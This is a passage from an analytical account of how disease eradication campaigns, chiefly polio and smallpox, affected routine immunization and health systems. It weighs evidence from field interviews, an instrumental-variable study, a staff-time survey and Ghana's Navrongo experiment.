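The effect of a day of campaign work on routine services depends on what the worker would otherwise have done. In SITE Town, some workers said they had not received a salary for five months, and some doctors stayed at their posts for only an hour or two a day. The daily payment for polio work, about $2.42, was more reliable than their wages. An official there pointed out that routine services also had problems when no campaign was running, and blamed management. In Rautahat, staff who often missed ordinary days did turn up to collect polio vaccine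 and could then at least be reached by phone. Taking such workers away for a campaign may do patients very little harm.

Even so, across all eight districts the campaigns took more working time from routine services than they gave back. In Nepal, 60 WHO staff and 14 UNICEF staff, many paid from polio funds, gave some help to other health services, while more than 92,000 government workers gave time to polio. One day of work from each government worker equals about five years of work by all 74 agency staff.

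Campaigns could also take money from routine services. In Angola the government paid over 80 per cent of the cost of polio campaigns, partly out of funds it gave municipalities for primary health care. In 2008 and 2009 a shortage of funds forced it to cut back vaccination visits to remote communities. India spent $250 million on polio in 2011, but routine services might not have gained from that money, since Bihar was regularly failing to spend the funds it already had for rural health.

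The campaigns also helped routine services in every district by improving refrigeration. Polio funds paid for freezers, vaccine carriers and repairs to keep the oral vaccine cold, and health workers used the same equipment for other vaccines. A nurse-midwife in Purba Champaran remembered that a messenger used to bring routine vaccine once a month. Freezers arrived with the first polio rounds in 1995, and after that she could hold a session every week. The move from monthly to weekly sessions could easily outweigh a few cancelled ones, at least in the early years, when there were few campaigns.

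### Age at the first campaign as a natural experiment

If governments send campaigns to places with weak services, researchers need differences in the number of campaigns that are unrelated to the quality of services. *The impact of supplementary immunization activities on routine vaccination coverage* (Chakrabarti, Grépin and Helleringer, 2019) uses differences that come from children's dates of birth.

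Suppose a national campaign takes place every six months, and two girls are born in the same village, one a week before a campaign and the other a week after it. By the time a survey team arrives, the older girl has lived through one more campaign. Their parents did not plan this, and both families use the same health post, so if the older girl is less likely to have had her routine vaccines, the extra campaign is a plausible reason.

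Economists call a variable like age at first campaign an instrument. It must affect the number of campaigns a child lives through, and it must have no other connection with whether she gets her routine vaccines. The calculation has two steps:

1. Estimate how the number of campaigns a child has lived through depends on her age at the first one.
2. Use the number predicted by the first step, in place of the actual number, to estimate how each extra campaign changes her chance of having all her routine vaccines.

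The data covered about 40,000 children aged one to four in five countries that mostly held national campaigns. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out years with irregular gaps between campaigns, because in those years a younger age at the first campaign would not reliably mean more campaigns in total. They counted a child as vaccinated if she had received the third DTP dose, the measles vaccine and the tuberculosis vaccine (BCG).

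| Country | Children with all three vaccines | Average campaigns per child | Fewer campaigns for each month older at the first | Change in vaccination per extra campaign (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 86.6% | 5.2 | 0.037 | −5.5 |
| Togo | 66.3% | 4.8 | 0.099 | −3.6 |
| Senegal | 73.6% | 4.5 | 0.146 | −1.3 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 54.1% | 9.9 | 0.417 | −0.6 (not significant) |
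| Gambia | 85.4% | 3.8 | 0.447 | −0.3 (not significant) |

The estimate is negative in all five countries and statistically significant in three. Chakrabarti and colleagues concluded that campaigns had reduced routine vaccination.

The Bangladesh estimate of a 5.5-point loss in coverage per campaign cannot hold for every campaign. The average child there had lived through 5.2 campaigns, so the total loss would be nearly 29 points, and coverage without campaigns would have been over 115 per cent. The largest constant loss that keeps coverage at or below 100 per cent is about 2.6 points per campaign, which is within the estimate's margin of error of roughly 1 to 10 points. The same calculation does not produce impossible coverage for Togo or Senegal.

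The table also suggests that the figure for Bangladesh is so high because it comes from dividing by a very small number. With a single instrument, the two-step estimate is the difference in vaccination divided by the difference in the number of campaigns. The published figures imply that Bangladeshi children who were a month older at their first campaign were about 0.2 points more likely to have all three vaccines. They had lived through only 0.037 fewer campaigns, and dividing 0.2 by 0.037 gives about 5.5. In the Gambia, a month's difference in age went with a difference of about 0.13 points in vaccination, but the divisor was 0.447, so the result was only 0.3.

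Before the division, the five countries are similar, with differences of 0.1 to 0.4 points for each month of age. The countries with the smallest divisors have the largest estimates. If age at the first campaign is even slightly related to vaccination for some other reason, the division multiplies the error by 27 in Bangladesh and by about two in the Gambia. Season of birth could be one such reason. If campaigns fall in the same months every year, a child's age at the first campaign depends partly on season of birth, and families may find it harder to reach a clinic in some seasons. Chakrabarti and colleagues adjusted for birth in the rainy season, which removes some of this error but perhaps not all.

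The pattern could also reflect real harm that the calculation misstates. Most routine vaccines are due in a child's first year, so a campaign that closes the health post when a baby is ten weeks old may make her miss a dose. The study also counted campaigns that came when a child was three, when few routine doses were left to disrupt. If so, the timing of the first campaign would matter more than the total number, and the harm shouldn't be expressed as a loss per campaign.

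Other studies give little reason to trust the size of the estimates. Helleringer had also co-written a 2016 study which found that polio campaigns increased the use of routine immunization in Bangladesh. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite it, along with research that found a positive effect in Bihar, a negative one in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh and a reduction in routine services in Cameroon. Their own results make it more likely that campaigns did some harm in Togo and Senegal, but leave the effect in Bangladesh unsettled.

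A 2013 South African study by Verguet and colleagues linked a measles vaccination campaign to a reduction in child and maternal health services. A measles campaign may disrupt clinics more than a polio campaign of the same length, because volunteers can give polio drops, but measles vaccine has to be injected by trained staff, whom clinics also need. But countries usually leave years between measles campaigns. A mother whose clinic is short of nurses for a fortnight may come back later, and a fall in visits during the campaign does not show whether her child missed a vaccine or got it late.

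### How tired workers and refusals reduced polio coverage

The studies so far treat the campaign as the cause and the routine service as what suffers. Neel and colleagues looked for effects in both directions. They drew on 276 interviews from Ethiopia, India and Nigeria and with officials at the global level, 175 of them from 2011–2012 and 101 from 2019, and drew a diagram of how each part of the system influenced the others. In northern India and northern Nigeria, the effects formed a sequence that ended by harming the campaign itself:

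1. Polio persisted where the health service was weak. The polio programme set up parallel structures there, with its own supervisors and staff, and ran more campaigns.
2. The campaigns still needed government health workers to go from door to door. They did this on top of their ordinary jobs, for little extra pay and often under several supervisors.
3. Over the years these workers grew tired and less willing to spend time persuading parents.
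4. Parents saw vaccinators at the door every month or two but could not get medicine at the clinic. Some began to refuse the polio drops.
5. Campaigns reached fewer children than they would have done otherwise. If the virus survived as a result, the programme had a reason to order more of them.

By 2011, UNICEF, WHO and a group of charities were paying more than 100 staff in a single district of northern India to track polio, talk to parents and supervise campaigns. Households across northern Nigeria had a polio campaign every other month for over a decade from the mid-2000s. In 2012, a national official in Nigeria wrote that the immunization system had become "a campaign-dependent service".

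The more campaigns a place had, the more its workers complained; where there were few, workers rarely mentioned fatigue. In parts of northern India, the same workers visited the same children several times in one month for separate polio vaccine, measles vaccine and vitamin A campaigns. People who did a few days of polio work a year were grateful for the allowance or indifferent to it, but those who did dozens of days felt insulted by $1.45 or $2.42 a day. A district official in Purba Champaran told Closser's researchers that the government had repeatedly threatened its polio workers and that they had now "closed their ears."

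Many parents refused polio vaccine for reasons unrelated to fear of it. In northern India, some turned vaccinators away because the government had not delivered the rice and pulses it owed them. A health official in Kano said that people needed malaria tablets more than polio vaccine. Another described parents who had to buy drugs elsewhere for a sick child because the hospital had none, and who then asked why the government was bringing polio drops to their house. Polio workers call these "demand refusals". Parents had realised that the government badly wanted their cooperation, and they used it to bargain.

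Bangladeshis had made the same complaint about smallpox vaccinators during the cholera epidemic, but polio campaigns came back year after year. The complaint gives some support to the Alma-Ata principle that communities should help set priorities. Henderson defended campaigns because they reach people whom clinics miss. If those people refuse the vaccine because the clinics are so poor, the campaign needs better clinics in order to vaccinate them.

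The interviews are convincing evidence that workers were tired and that some parents refused for these reasons, but weaker evidence of how much this reduced coverage. The researchers attached no figures to the links in their diagram, and they interviewed few parents, so most of what they learned about refusals came from staff. The study is also not fully independent of Closser's, which supplied the earlier 175 interviews. Some refusals had other causes, such as the rumours behind the Nigerian boycott. And India still got rid of polio with as many as 12 campaigns a year in some areas, though tired workers may have delayed this.

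Wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan (Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues, 2026, *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region*). Neel and colleagues report that demand refusals and dangers to health workers had increased there. In SITE Town, Karachi, families displaced from Afghanistan asked polio workers why they were saving children there while children were dying in the war at home. The workers could do nothing about those deaths, and hearing the question campaign after campaign wore many of them down.

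### Co-delivery of other services

Neel and colleagues found that refusals and fatigue eased when vaccinators offered something else along with the polio drops, a practice they call co-delivery. Co-delivery made sense to parents and saved workers a second trip to the same houses.

India tried this on a large scale. In 2009 its remaining polio was concentrated in 107 blocks, or subdistricts, where children were catching the disease even after several doses of vaccine. Under the 107 Block Plan, the government and its partners also filled vacant doctors' posts, built some latrines, and worked on routine immunization, breastfeeding, diarrhoea and sanitation. In Bihar alone, up to 1,500 people visited families to talk about these subjects as well as polio. India stopped having polio cases within about two years. The plan probably contributed, but the polio campaigns were also improving, and Bihar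 had its own programme to raise routine coverage at the same time. *Performance and determinants of routine immunization coverage* (Weiss, Choudhary and Solomon, 2013) examined a separate project in Uttar Pradesh that made stronger routine immunization a core part of its polio strategy.

Nigeria began holding Immunization Plus Days in 2006. Teams carried polio drops and vitamin A to people's homes, and clinics offered other vaccines, deworming tablets and mosquito nets. Some also handed out soap and sweets. A supervisor in Kumbotso said families called to ask why his team had not come to them. But when another worker gave a vaccinated child a whistle, the mother threw it away and collapsed. Her neighbours thought the worker had poisoned her, and the district head had to step in.

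Co-delivery is a partial remedy. Handing out extra supplies every six weeks doesn't provide treatment for a child who falls ill between visits, and it makes the community more dependent on a programme that is meant to end.

### Ethiopia's use of polio funds

Ethiopia's government took the diagonal approach and set out to use polio money for the general health service, which went further than adding supplies to a campaign.

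A 2002 report by the Ethiopian government and the World Bank, quoted in the web supplement, found that donors preferred campaigns to routine immunization because campaigns were more politically visible. Ethiopia's routine programme had asked for $6.9 million for 2001, excluding salaries, and was about $4 million short. Local governments were supposed to pay for transport and for the allowances of staff who vaccinated in outlying villages, but many had no budget for these costs.

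Polio money filled part of the gap. Some donors let the government use polio equipment for routine vaccination between campaigns. As far as donors' conditions allowed, the government also spent polio money on things both programmes needed, such as refrigerators, vehicles, disease surveillance and training. According to Neel and colleagues, health workers at polio-funded training sessions also learned about deworming and how to recognise fistula, an injury from childbirth. Polio funds helped diagnose and track measles, rubella, rotavirus and influenza. A health worker told Closser's researchers that damaged refrigerators were repaired when there was a campaign.

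The 2002 report warned that relying on polio money was risky because it would shrink as the disease disappeared. Access to health care remained uneven, and Ethiopia had several more polio outbreaks after it first eliminated the disease in 2001. In South Omo, campaigns still closed health posts that had only one worker, though a working refrigerator is worth closing for a few days a year. Unlike northern Nigeria, Ethiopia usually held one or two national campaigns a year, with up to five local ones in high-risk areas, which left its workers time for their other duties.

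### What separates harmful campaigns from harmless ones

The harm to routine services depends most on how many campaigns a district runs each year. Closser and colleagues observed interrupted services and public dissatisfaction mainly in districts with many campaigns a year, and Neel and colleagues found the same pattern for fatigue. No study has established a safe number, but Rwanda, Ethiopia and southern India coped with one or two a year without much harm, while serious complaints came from places with eight or more. The districts in between had few enough problems to suggest that three or four a year are usually manageable.

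Frequent campaigns and weak services nearly always occurred together, because polio survived where services were weak. SITE Town and Kumbotso both had many campaigns, poor management, poverty and violent unrest, so nobody can say how much of the harm each factor caused. Purba Champaran helps a little in separating these causes. Its services were also weak, and it had more campaign days than either of the other two places, but its managers planned around the campaigns and kept the health posts open. Its workers still got tired, which suggests that closures depend more on management and fatigue more on the number of campaigns.

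Staffing explains some of the other differences. Camucuio had low routine coverage and four campaigns a year, but its vaccinators were mostly students, teachers, traders and farmers, so the nurses could stay at work. People without medical training can give polio drops, but using them to give an injected vaccine is much harder. A health post with only one nurse will close whenever a campaign needs her, even if campaigns are rare, as usually happened in South Omo.

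Closser and colleagues found that the benefits of polio work also depended on whether government policy makers sought them. Ethiopia, for example, negotiated over how it could spend polio money. Where international agencies supplied their own supervisors instead, campaigns ran on time but clinics changed little.

Campaigns do the most harm in the places where polio is hardest to stop, so running fewer of them there would carry some risk. It would also leave many of the clinics' problems unsolved. In SITE Town, for example, health workers would have more free days but would still be waiting for overdue salaries.

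## Does the capacity built by a campaign last?

A campaign that takes nurses away from their clinics may still benefit a health service if it leaves something useful behind, and advocates of eradication often argue that campaigns do. The Center for Global Development, for instance, credits the smallpox campaign with strengthening routine immunization in developing countries.

Campaigns create capacity by training people, equipping laboratories and drawing maps. Other programmes sometimes borrow the staff in an emergency, while the campaign is still paying their wages. But the capacity lasts only if somebody keeps paying for it after the campaign's money runs out, and training records and successful emergency responses don't show that anyone will.

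### From smallpox to the Expanded Programme on Immunization

The strongest claim for smallpox eradication is that it led to the Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI). The World Health Assembly set up the programme in 1974 to help countries vaccinate children against diphtheria, pertussis, tetanus, measles, polio and tuberculosis. Global vaccination coverage was then about 5 per cent. In an anniversary article in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2014), D. A. Henderson traced the idea to Africa, where his staff saw how many children one vaccinator could reach in a day and wondered why they weren't using more vaccines.

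In many countries, smallpox teams had already begun giving other vaccines, including those against measles, yellow fever and tuberculosis. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, they also trained many thousands of health workers and often gave them the only field supervision they ever had. By 1988, a substantial number of people from the programme held senior posts in national and international organisations. Ciro de Quadros, who had worked on smallpox in Ethiopia, became head of EPI in the Americas in 1976. He began by persuading each government to appoint a national immunization manager.

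The smallpox budget did not carry over in the same way. WHO had more than 100 smallpox staff at the programme's height, but EPI started with one full-time medical officer, a secretary and some part-time help from other divisions. Rafe Henderson, its first full-time director and no relation of D. A. Henderson, recalled that it "sputtered along". In 1977, the year of the last natural smallpox case, EPI was about to close for lack of money. Halfdan Mahler saved it with just over $1 million from WHO's regular budget. The money supported eight professional and four secretarial staff. In an average year, WHO had spent more than twice that amount from the same budget on smallpox.

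Rafe Henderson thought the breakthrough came later, when UNICEF joined in and James Grant paid for national programmes and scolded national leaders into supporting them. EPI therefore survived because of Mahler, who opposed further eradication campaigns, and grew in large part because of Grant, who supported selective primary health care.

EPI also needed equipment that the smallpox campaign had not. Smallpox vaccine tolerated heat, but the other vaccines needed a cold chain, the refrigerators and insulated boxes that keep a vaccine cold from the factory to the child. John Lloyd and James Cheyne of WHO worked on this with UNICEF, which soon supplied newly designed refrigerators and cold boxes. They wrote the first training course in three weeks, tested it in Nepal and three other countries, and had it ready to distribute within four months. In what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo,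 where electricity was scarce, the programme had to keep buying kerosene for its refrigerators.

American officials had worried about such continuing costs in the 1960s. One plan was to vaccinate a quarter of the children in several countries against measles each year and then leave their governments to carry on. Measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and these governments could not afford even 10 cents for yellow fever vaccine. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) proposed adding smallpox vaccination, partly because the vaccine cost a cent or two and governments could keep using it. But they no longer needed this affordable vaccine after smallpox was eradicated.

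The smallpox programme's methods spread slowly. Some health programmes adopted its sample surveys and its use of case reports to direct the work, but *Lessons and Benefits* complains that most authorities in 1988 still judged progress by counting vaccinations or patients. India's health workers had searched house to house for smallpox, but a 1989 review of the country's immunization programme found almost no disease surveillance.

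The smallpox campaign probably brought EPI forward by some years, though nobody can say by how many. EPI's growth in the 1980s depended on new funding.

### The savings from ending smallpox

Eradication should also free the money that governments used to spend on preventing a disease. *Lessons and Benefits* puts the worldwide cost of smallpox in 1967 at more than $1,350 million. The eradication programme cost an average of $23 million a year, and by one estimate the United States now recoups its entire contribution every 26 days.

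Most of the estimated saving did not come from health budgets. About $1,000 million of it was income that people in developing countries would have earned, beyond what they consumed, if smallpox had not killed them. Preventing these deaths was the campaign's main benefit, but health ministers could not spend that income on clinics. Developing countries spent about $50 million a year on smallpox vaccination and $20 million on patients' care, or roughly three cents for each of their 2,500 million people. Part of this was staff time, which might have gone to other patients but would not have become available as cash.

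The United States was spending $93 million a year on smallpox vaccination, more than all the developing countries together spent on vaccination and care. Eradication therefore saved money mostly in rich countries, and the savings would help clinics in poor countries only if governments decided to send them there.

*20th Century Disease Eradication Programs & Their Legacies for Health Systems* (Whitacre, Agarwal and Moon, 2021) reviewed six programmes, from the US hookworm campaign that began in 1909 to the current guinea worm campaign. It found useful legacies in services, staffing, information, leadership and medical supplies, but none in how countries pay for health care. It suggested that programmes meant to be temporary had not made lasting finance a priority.

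### What earlier campaigns left behind

Brazil is one of the clearest examples of campaign capacity that lasted. During the smallpox campaign it set up surveillance units with help from WHO and its regional office. Eventually every state had a unit and managed it itself. These units were the beginning of the national surveillance system that Brazil formally established in 1975, four years after smallpox disappeared from the Americas. State management probably helped the units survive, because they already had a place in government when the campaign ended.

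The malaria eradication programme left less capacity behind. Its staff drew maps of house locations, which in some countries were the best available. Smallpox teams reportedly used the maps, but later health workers neglected them. Sri Lanka's malaria surveillance had been a model for other countries, but it weakened enough for the disease to return in the late 1960s.

The two programmes also had different plans for their village volunteers. Malaria managers used volunteers mainly to help collect blood samples and gave them few resources or training opportunities. The leaders of the guinea worm programme hoped from early on that village workers would later join the primary health care service. In Ghana and Nigeria, health workers have also used the guinea worm reporting network for tetanus and leprosy. But the guinea worm programme is still running, so we cannot yet tell what governments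 will keep when it closes.

Whitacre and colleagues warned that sponsors, leaders and supporters of eradication programmes had written most of the literature they reviewed, which probably made it too favourable. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of polio eradication, paid for the review by Whitacre and colleagues. Other specialists have claimed less for campaigns, and a set of principles published by the CDC states that eradication programmes "cannot correct the deficiencies of existing health systems".

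### How polio-funded staff spent their time

Polio eradication has had far longer than the smallpox campaign to affect health services. By 2012 its international partners were paying nearly 28,000 people in ten priority countries. These workers investigated cases of paralysis, supervised campaigns and helped draw up microplans, which are detailed local plans for reaching every settlement. The polio initiative wanted them to spend at least half their time strengthening immunization in general.

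*Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* (van den Ent, Swift and colleagues, 2017) used a survey that the Boston Consulting Group carried out in 2013 and 2014. In it, 467 managers divided their teams' time among ten kinds of work. They reported that their teams spent, on average, 46 per cent of their time on polio and 22 per cent on routine immunization.

| Country | Polio-funded staff, 2012 | Time on polio | Time on routine immunization | DTP3 coverage, 2013 | DTP3 coverage, 2015 |
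|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 3,198 | 74% | 16% | 70% | 78% |
| Angola | 121 | 29% | 26% | 77% | 64% |
| Chad | 171 | 40% | 32% | 48% | 55% |
| DR Congo | 199 | 39% | 23% | 74% | 81% |
| Ethiopia | 130 | 44% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| India | 9,743 | 44% | 28% | 83% | 87% |
| Nigeria | 11,181 | 37% | 22% | 46% | 56% |
| Pakistan | 2,598 | 64% | 18% | 72% | 72% |
| Somalia | 212 | 54% | 18% | 42% | 42% |
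| South Sudan | 390 | 27% | 15% | 45% | 31% |

If the average is right, polio funds were paying for the equivalent of about 6,000 full-time workers in routine immunization in these countries. Polio staff also worked on measles, new vaccines, maternal health and other matters. Van den Ent and colleagues counted most of this as immunization-related and arrived at 47 per cent of staff time, just short of the target. Without maternal and child health, nutrition and general work on health systems, the figure would be 38 per cent.

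The managers had reasons to give generous estimates. The polio initiative had set a target for their staff, its partner agencies distributed the questionnaire, and the questionnaire also covered what might be lost if polio funding fell. More than half of the roughly 1,000 managers did not reply, and those who did estimated other people's time without timesheets. The consultants interviewed senior officials in each country to check the results, but these officials may have had the same reasons to make polio money look useful.

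Some differences between countries are too large to dismiss as flattery. Teams in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where polio was still spreading, spent far more of their time on polio than teams in most countries that had stopped it. We would expect this if staff turned to other work as polio declined.

It is hard to judge from the survey how much that other work achieved. Angola's teams spent the largest share of their time on immunization work other than polio, yet DTP3 coverage there fell by 13 percentage points in two years. Afghanistan's teams spent the smallest share, and coverage rose by 8 points. Wars, budgets and government staff also affect coverage, and Angola had only 121 polio-funded workers. Van den Ent and colleagues acknowledged that a causal link was hard to establish.

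In Chad, efforts to revive routine immunization depended largely on polio-funded staff, both in the capital and in the districts. The more useful these staff are to a clinic, the more it loses if polio funding ends and nobody takes over their salaries.

### Nigeria's Ebola outbreak of 2014

The best-known example of borrowed polio capacity is Nigeria's response to Ebola, which reached the country in 2014 during the West African epidemic. To stop an Ebola outbreak, health workers have to find everyone who has been in contact with a patient, watch them for symptoms, and isolate those who fall ill before they infect others.

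Nigeria's polio programme had people who knew how to do such work, and it ran emergency operations centres where the government and its partners coordinated the campaigns. *The effects of polio eradication efforts on health systems* (Rodriguez, Neel and colleagues, 2021) reports that experienced polio staff traced contacts and did other field work, and that Nigeria stopped the outbreak quickly. *The contribution of the polio eradication initiative on the operations and outcomes* (Nsubuga, Masiira and colleagues, 2018) also reports that the country relied heavily on polio resources.

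The polio staff plausibly saved lives, because training new contact tracers takes time and each missed contact could have started another chain of infection. Nobody can say how many more people would have died without them, since other doctors and officials in Nigeria were also working on the outbreak.

The staff were available in 2014 partly because polio eradication had missed its original deadline of 2000. If Nigeria had met that deadline and the donors had then left, many of these people might have been in other jobs when Ebola arrived. The episode shows how useful a standing force of field workers can be, and it is a good argument for paying for one permanently, but it does not show that a campaign leaves such a force behind when it succeeds.

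*A qualitative exploration of the contributions of Polio Eradication Initiative* (Akinyemi, Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) describes more ordinary benefits, based on 29 interviews with Nigerian health workers in 2018. Several said that polio work had taught them to plan, coordinate with other agencies and anticipate problems. Workers can keep these skills when they change jobs, but they cannot take with them the ample funding, strong political support and sense of urgency that interviewees thought polio had and other programmes lacked. Interviewees also complained about heavy workloads and clashes between polio and other duties. Only three of the 29 were front-line workers, so the interviews mostly reflect the opinions of officials and partner agencies.

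Akinyemi and colleagues also cite a rise in Nigeria's DTP3 coverage from 21 per cent in 1989 to 66 per cent in 2014. The later figure is doubtful because the WHO and UNICEF estimates in the staff-time survey put coverage at 46 per cent in 2013 and 56 per cent in 2015. Coverage clearly improved, but the interviews cannot show how much of the improvement came from polio work.

### India's polio network

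India began using its polio staff for other work on a large scale in 2011, the year of its last wild polio cases. Staff paid by the international partners started visiting routine immunization sessions to monitor them, and district task forces met to review the results and decide what to correct. The polio teams also trained other health workers. In the survey of managers, India's teams spent more of their time on routine immunization than those of any other country except Chad. Local people, often women, took over from outsiders in persuading families to accept vaccination, and also promoted child health and birth registration.

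DTP3 coverage in India rose from 83 to 87 per cent between 2013 and 2015. The government was running its own immunization programme throughout, so the polio network accounts for only part of this gain. After the country's last polio case, the network's staff still spent 44 per cent of their time on polio, because India had to guard against the virus returning from abroad.

India was better placed than most countries to keep what the polio campaign had built. Its government provided most of the programme's money, and domestic manufacturers could make the vaccine. The health service has also adopted the maps that polio workers used to organise their visits to families. But international partners were still paying for nearly 10,000 jobs in 2012, and taking over those salaries is a much larger commitment than adopting the maps.

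### Ownership and the develop-distort analysis

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a pattern in such cases. They used a framework called the Develop–Distort Dilemma, which starts from the idea that a well-meant programme can damage a health system when its immediate target takes priority over the system's long-term needs. A single programme can develop one part of the system and distort another. The framework examines six aspects of a programme:

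- who takes part and who has influence
- which activities the programme makes possible
- what people come to expect of it
- whether it reaches everyone
- whether the country owns and pays for it
- what it costs

The researchers applied it to documents and interviews from Afghanistan, Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, and from officials at the global level. (They report 176 interviews in the abstract and 193 in the table of respondents.) Nobody they interviewed gave information about cost, so the analysis cannot show whether the benefits were worth the money. The analysis also comes from the same research project as the 29 Nigerian interviews, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

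Laboratories and surveillance did well. Bangladesh adapted its national polio laboratory to track measles and rubella, and an Indonesian respondent said laboratories there had done much the same. Polio teams also found people whom no health worker had listed, such as families in India who camped outside a village for a few days before moving on. Governments have found it hard to reach such families with other services because house-to-house work is expensive.

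Government ownership of the programme was much weaker. Many governments had voted for polio eradication in 1988 without considering it a priority of their own, and officials often saw it as the partners' work. Its funding often went to WHO and UNICEF, which then did jobs that a health ministry would normally do. One global official said this was "dis-incentivizing the government from doing them". Another thought that polio money had let some governments "off the hook". The polio initiative wanted governments to own the data, but respondents disputed that they did. In practice, WHO held much of the local information, and some ministries had no means of storing or analysing it.

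By the early 2000s the leaders of the polio initiative had separated it from the Expanded Programme on Immunization, because they thought that improving routine immunization would take a generation. The separation let polio managers move faster and show progress more easily, and respondents thought it had contributed to the initiative's success. It also meant that much of the work in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria took place outside the ordinary health service. An Afghan official said that his staff preferred polio work because it had better facilities and pay, and that visiting officials told provincial workers to concentrate on the campaign.

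Repeated optimism also made it harder to keep staff. When WHO thought eradication was close, it moved workers to short-term contracts to limit its future obligations. Eradication did not come, and some people spent more than ten years on one-year contracts. WHO's caution is understandable, but it left experienced workers with little job security and ministries with no stable workforce to absorb.

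Countries that had built polio work into routine immunization from the beginning, such as Indonesia and Bangladesh, had less to hand over, and their health workers could carry on. Early integration probably helps, which suggests that governments and donors should combine the two from the start, but seven countries are too few to separate its effect from that of stronger health services. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that strong health systems absorbed polio work more fully, while in weak ones the polio programme essentially became the means of delivering care. Indonesia might have kept its laboratories anyway, because its government could pay for them.

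### Planning for the end of polio money

Most people agree that somebody should plan for the end of polio funding, but they disagree about when to start. Some global officials told Rodriguez and colleagues that planning should have begun years earlier. Others wanted to wait until the virus was gone, because they feared that talk of closing the programme would distract people from eradication. Their fear has some basis, since political interest in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito Soper had targeted, faded in parts of the Americas once it had disappeared there. But a ministry that starts planning only after the last case may have to find money for thousands of salaries in its next budget.

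The official bodies for planning the transition were short-lived. The polio initiative's partners set up an independent board to monitor the transition in 2017, but respondents said it seldom met. In July 2018 the initiative abolished its own transition management group and left WHO to lead the work. Officials had not agreed on which assets could be dropped, which ones should move to routine services and which ones countries would still need to watch for polio. Countries also faced losing more than one donor. Bangladesh, for example, expected polio support to end in 2019 and support from Gavi, the international vaccine fund, to end in 2022.

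In 2017, Nsubuga and colleagues surveyed 127 African health workers in 43 countries. They wanted to hear from people outside the polio programme, who would have less reason to praise it, but 45 per cent of those who replied had at some time held polio-funded posts. Seventy-two per cent of respondents expected surveillance for other diseases to weaken when polio money ended, and 69 per cent expected other activities to run short of funds. Eighty-nine per cent thought governments should maintain what polio money had paid for, but more than half of those who answered a separate question doubted that governments could sustain the gains.

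Predictions like these can be exaggerated, because people who fear losing money have a reason to warn of disaster. The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test. To judge the results, researchers would need to count a country's surveillance officers, laboratories and vaccination sessions before and after the cuts, and find out who now pays for them. A government's announcement that it has taken over a network would not be enough, because a surveillance officer can move to the ministry's payroll and still have no fuel for her motorcycle to investigate a case of paralysis in the next district.

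## Did primary health care deliver where it was tried?

A government that takes over the salaries of a campaign's field workers has begun to pay for a permanent service, as the delegates at Alma-Ata wanted. Advocates of eradication can fairly ask for evidence about such services that is as strict as the evidence about campaigns. Broad services might improve health but cost more than a poor country can pay. Or they might be affordable and good at treating everyday illness, but unable to stop an epidemic disease without a campaign.

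### The Navrongo experiment

By the early 1990s, Ghana's health ministry had tried two ways of bringing care to villages. In 1989, in six pilot districts, it began training volunteers who were to earn their pay by selling medicines. *Implementation of the Community-based Health Planning and Services (CHPS)* reports that a 1992 internal evaluation exposed the limits of relying on them. The ministry also hired more than 2,000 community health nurses. Phillips, Bawah and Binka report in *Accelerating reproductive and child health programme impact with community-based services* that the villages had nowhere for these nurses to live. Managers posted them to health centres on average more than 10 kilometres from the households they served, and few patients came.

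The Navrongo Health Research Centre, in Ghana's poorest region, set up an experiment to compare the two approaches. It divided a rural district of about 139,000 people into four areas and drew lots to decide what each would get. In the first, nurses moved into the villages. The villagers built each nurse a house that was also her clinic, and she visited every household once every 90 days. In the second, village committees chose volunteers, mostly men, who had two weeks of training and carried drugs for fever and malaria but no antibiotics or vaccines. The third area had both nurses and volunteers, and the fourth kept its ordinary clinics as a comparison.

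All four areas had the same number of health workers per resident and the same supplies. The experiment therefore tested where nurses should live and whether volunteers helped, not the effect of hiring more nurses.

By Phillips and colleagues' figures, child mortality fell from 224 to 100 per thousand between 1995 and 2003 in the combined experimental area, and from 212 to 145 in the comparison area, where mosquito nets and vitamin A were also saving lives. If mortality in the experimental area had fallen only as fast as in the comparison area, it would have reached about 153. On these figures, the programme prevented about a third of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. (The paper gives the rates per thousand person-years, but the district's records for 1993–2000 contain 4,870 deaths in about 118,000 child-years, or 41 per thousand. The larger numbers look like deaths before the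 age of five per thousand births.)

*The effect of community nurses and health volunteers on child mortality* (Pence, Nyarko and colleagues, 2007) reports a much weaker effect in the project's first five years. The table shows these results alongside vaccination figures from an earlier paper by the same group, *The Impact of the Navrongo Community Health and Family Planning Project*.

| Area | Change in under-five mortality, first five years | One-year-olds vaccinated against measles, 1996–1999 |
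|---|---|---|
| Nurses in villages | −14% | 48% |
| Volunteers | +14% | 52% |
| Nurses and volunteers | +8% | 49% |
| Comparison | −4% | 37% |

Time may explain some of the difference between the two results. In the earlier paper, Pence and colleagues found the clearest benefit among children aged two to four who had lived near a village nurse for at least two years, whose mortality was nearly 60 per cent lower than expected. Phillips and colleagues had three more years of data, so they would have seen more of this delayed effect. But they also wrote that mortality followed the same path in both areas with nurses, and in the first five years it plainly had not. Phillips was an author of both papers, and neither explains how mortality in the area with nurses and volunteers went from a small rise to a steep fall. Later accounts report an even larger effect. *The Ghana essential health interventions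 program* gives a fall of 68 per cent where nurses lived and describes mortality in the comparison areas as relatively unchanged, although it had dropped by almost a third.

Each approach was tried in only one area, so the design can't settle the matter. If the area with nurses had a good harvest or a better road in those years, its children might have done better anyway, and no statistical adjustment can rule this out. The researchers knew this when they planned the project, but they could not divide the district further without cutting across chiefs' territories and clinics' catchment areas.

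The results for volunteers were the most awkward for supporters of Alma-Ata, who wanted local people with brief training to do much of the work. In the area that had only volunteers, the death rate among children in their second year of life roughly doubled. Pence and colleagues had not yet analysed the causes of death, but they suspected that mothers who would once have taken children with pneumonia to a clinic for antibiotics were taking them to the volunteer, who gave them paracetamol. Phillips and colleagues, who had data from a longer period, found no harm from volunteers but no benefit to child survival.

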